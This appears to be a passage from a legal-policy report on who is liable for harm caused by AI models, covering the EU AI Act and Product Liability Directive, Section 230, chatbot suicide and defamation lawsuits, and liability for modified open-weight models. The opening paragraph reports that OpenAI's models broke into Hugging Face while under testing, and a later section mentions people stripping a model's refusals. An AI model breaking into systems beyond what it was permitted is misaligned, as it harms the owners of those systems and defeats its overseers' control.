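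The withdrawal matters for harm during testing, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) identifies as one of the disputed areas. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing them and had not put them on the market, so the Product Liability Directive probably would not have applied. Hugging Face couldn't have used it anyway, because it is a company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

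### The AI Act's division of duties

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, divides duties among the company that trains a general-purpose model, the company that builds a system on it, and the deployer, who uses the system at work. These are the main duties and the exceptions for open-source releases:

| Role | Example | Main duties | Effect of an open-source release |
|---|---|---|---|
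| Model provider | A company that trains a language model | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data | Removes most documentation duties, but not the other two |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | A company that trains one of the most capable models | All of the above, plus safety testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No exemption |
| System provider | A company that turns the model into a tool for sorting patients | Manage risks and allow human oversight if the system is high-risk; tell people when they are dealing with AI | Removes the duties for ordinary systems, but not for high-risk ones or the duty to tell people |
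| Deployer | A hospital that uses the tool | Follow the instructions and supervise a high-risk system | No separate exemption |

The open-source exemption for models is narrow. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences restrict who may use them or require some users to buy a separate licence. Amazon's terms for large resellers of Ergo would probably disqualify it. The most capable open-weight models may also exceed the threshold for systemic risk, in which case no licence would exempt them.

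Many of the duties are not yet in force. The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the division suits agents. Lawmakers assumed that a system's risks would stay fairly stable and that each company would have a clear role. When an agent chooses its own tools and passes work to other agents, the hospital may know very little about the model, and the model provider may know nothing about the hospital.

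Regulators can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but a fine doesn't compensate victims. A breach can still help a victim win compensation, because under the Product Liability Directive a court must presume a product is defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The delays to the AI Act therefore make some compensation claims harder to win.

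### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230, the law that reversed the Prodigy ruling, protects an online service only from liability for information that somebody else provided. A chatbot's user supplies the prompt, but the company's model composes the answer, so the company has probably helped to develop the information and lost the protection. The company would have a better argument for protection if the model had only quoted a web page word for word.

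No American court appears to have ruled directly on the question. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less useful to defendants by holding that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick objected that the law's main benefit had been to end bad cases before they became expensive. A chatbot company relying on Section 230 might now win and still have to pay for years of litigation.

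Courts have begun to treat a company's AI answers as its own statements, or at least to let legal claims on that basis proceed. A Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers that had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI Overviews* (2026), the court considered the overview Google's own content, unlike a list of links. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections found in none of its sources.

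The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over answers from its former chatbot, Bard, that allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault. Judge Meghan Adams let the case go ahead in July 2026. Claims Journal reports that Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Starbuck still has to prove his claims. In a similar case in 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist who saw the false statement hadn't believed it.

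### The chatbot cases

The American cases on physical harm that have progressed furthest concern suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In a motion quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. It argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech, and that product liability law didn't apply to a service or to ideas.

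In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* describes. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. Character Technologies and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. No jury heard the case and no higher court reviewed the ruling, so other judges may rule differently.

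The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also said OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and had chosen not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

In a court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both claims could be true, and the chatbot could still have made things worse in other messages. A court can examine this because a complete record of the conversations exists.

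In February 2026 a California court decided to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). The coordinated cases include the Raine case (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated litigation (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, including one from a father in Lebanon (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The courts had still not settled whether OpenAI was liable.

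Other lawsuits involve harm to third parties, which is closer to misuse. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. In another case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the dispute over whether free speech protects the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own lawsuits against OpenAI in October, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

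All these cases concern chatbots that a large company ran on its own service. Each company had money, kept records and could have changed how its chatbot behaved. The cases therefore give little guidance on who is liable for harm done with a model that somebody ran at home.

### American statutes

Three California laws took effect in January 2026. Under AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still deny that it caused the harm. SB 243 sets safety rules for companion chatbots and lets people injured by a violation sue. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, so SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue. New York's RAISE Act, which places similar duties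 on developers, is due to take effect in January 2027.

A broader federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his administration's policy, which put some of those laws in doubt. Most claims still depend on each state's ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

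### One phishing email by three routes

Suppose the fake payroll email tricks a nurse into revealing a password, the gang then locks the hospital's records, and a patient has a severe allergic reaction because the doctors can't look up the patient's allergies. The gang is liable on every route, but it may never be found. The patient can also sue the hospital if its security was careless. This is probably the most realistic claim, because the hospital is easy to find and likely to be insured.

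| Route | Whom else the patient could try to sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, and the company whose app passed on the request | Proving a defect or carelessness when the email looked like ordinary office mail |
| Downloaded weights on a rented server | The developer, the site that hosted the weights, and the cloud company | The developer may be abroad, and none of them saw the email |
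| The user's own machine | The developer and the site that hosted the weights | Nobody may be able to prove which model wrote the email |

In the EU, the provider of a hosted model counts as a manufacturer. Because it still controls the software, it is also liable for defects that appear after release and for missing safety updates. The gang's crime does not reduce the provider's liability to the patient. But the patient has to show that the model was defective, and a phishing email can look like an ordinary message from a payroll office. The case would be much stronger if the user had openly asked for help stealing passwords and the provider's filters had let the request through.

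In the United States, the patient could sue for negligence or a defective product, and the provider would argue that the gang caused the injury. The hospital would find it harder to recover its own costs. American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, as Nobel and colleagues explain, and the EU directive does not cover businesses. The hospital would probably have to rely on its insurance.

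The cloud company is unlikely to be liable unless it ignored a warning, because it only rented out the server. An inference provider that sold answers from the same open-weight model would be in a position closer to a hosted provider's, because it could have read the request and refused it.

The directive lets a victim claim from the importer of a foreign product, such as one developed by a Chinese company with no European office. But there may be no importer if someone downloaded the file directly. The victim can then ask a distributor to name a responsible company in the EU, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month.

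A site such as Hugging Face could arguably count as a distributor, though this is untested and may depend on whether hosting free files is part of its business. If courts accepted the argument, European victims would have a defendant they could find. The site would also have a strong reason to refuse models from developers without a European representative, which would make it more of a gatekeeper.

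American developers commonly publish weights under licences that disclaim all liability. An injured patient never agreed to the licence, so the disclaimer should matter less than the developer's lack of control. The developer can argue that publishing the weights was too remote from the injury to make it liable.

If the gang ran the model on its own computer, the same claims against the developer and the hosting site exist in theory, but the patient probably can't show which model the gang used. The directive's rules on evidence help only once the patient has identified a defendant. Unless the police seize the gang's computer, the patient has only the hospital to sue. If the hospital took reasonable care, there may be nobody with money who owes the patient anything.

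The EU directive allows, but does not require, governments to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

### When somebody has changed the weights

Intermediaries modify many open-weight models before supplying them to users. Under the EU directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Where safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it and it makes the product more dangerous or creates a new hazard.

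A company that adapts an open-weight model to give medical advice would therefore be liable for defects in its product, including any in the underlying model. If the original developer had supplied the model commercially, each could be liable for the full amount. If a hobbyist had developed the model, the victim could claim only from the company.

A person who removes a model's refusals and posts the result under a false name is much harder to sue. That person may be impossible to find, or may fall outside the directive because they did not act as a business. The original developer, if sued, would argue that the defect did not exist when it published the model. A victim could answer that safeguards anyone can remove in an afternoon were defective from the start, but no court has decided whether users are entitled to expect safeguards that are harder to remove.

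Every competent developer knows that people will remove its model's refusals. Oddly, if the developer writes this in its risk assessment, the wording on foreseen changes may also mean that whoever removes them no longer counts as a manufacturer under this rule.

Under the AI Act, by contrast, a modifier generally takes on a model provider's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, according to the Commission's guidelines. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so a modifier can make a model much more dangerous without taking on those duties.

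### Should developers pay for harm from open-weight models?

Nobel and colleagues explain how American law may currently reward companies for publishing a model's weights, the least reversible choice. A company that keeps logs and publishes safety tests creates evidence that victims can use against it, while one that publishes weights "as is" and gives up control can say it had no way to prevent later misuse. Supporters of developer liability want to correct this incentive. If developers had to pay for foreseeable harm, they would have more reason to test a model before release, filter its training data, or keep it hosted instead of publishing its weights.

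Critics answer that the rule would most burden people who did little harm. Google can afford a long lawsuit, but a small team can't, even if it would eventually win. Fear of being sued could therefore stop independent developers from publishing and leave the market to the largest companies. A general safety rule can have the same effect. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed monitoring and other duties after release that nobody can perform on copies held by other people.

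Nobel and colleagues propose treating each component of an AI system separately. The law could penalise reckless distribution of dangerous weights while protecting developers who publish documentation, system prompts and safety tests. It could also recognise partial openness, such as letting auditors inspect a dataset without publishing it. Businesses that use open models could have a duty to read the safety information and to take more care with riskier uses. Hosting sites could be liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, though this might discourage useful services.

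Protecting disclosure is a good idea, and both sides could accept it. But most of the disagreement is about releasing model weights, and courts would still have to decide which releases were reckless. Under Calabresi's principle, a developer that skipped cheap filtering and published a model with detailed knowledge of biological weapons could fairly be held liable, because nobody else could have prevented the harm so easily. The case is weaker against the developer of a good coding model that also turns out to be good at hacking, because the two skills overlap heavily.

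Even a fair liability rule would not always get victims paid. An attack that shut down hospitals across several countries could cost more than the developer owned, leaving it in the same position as Shavell's start-up. Liability for the most dangerous models would therefore need the backing of compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund, and insurers would have to be willing to cover a risk that nobody has yet measured.
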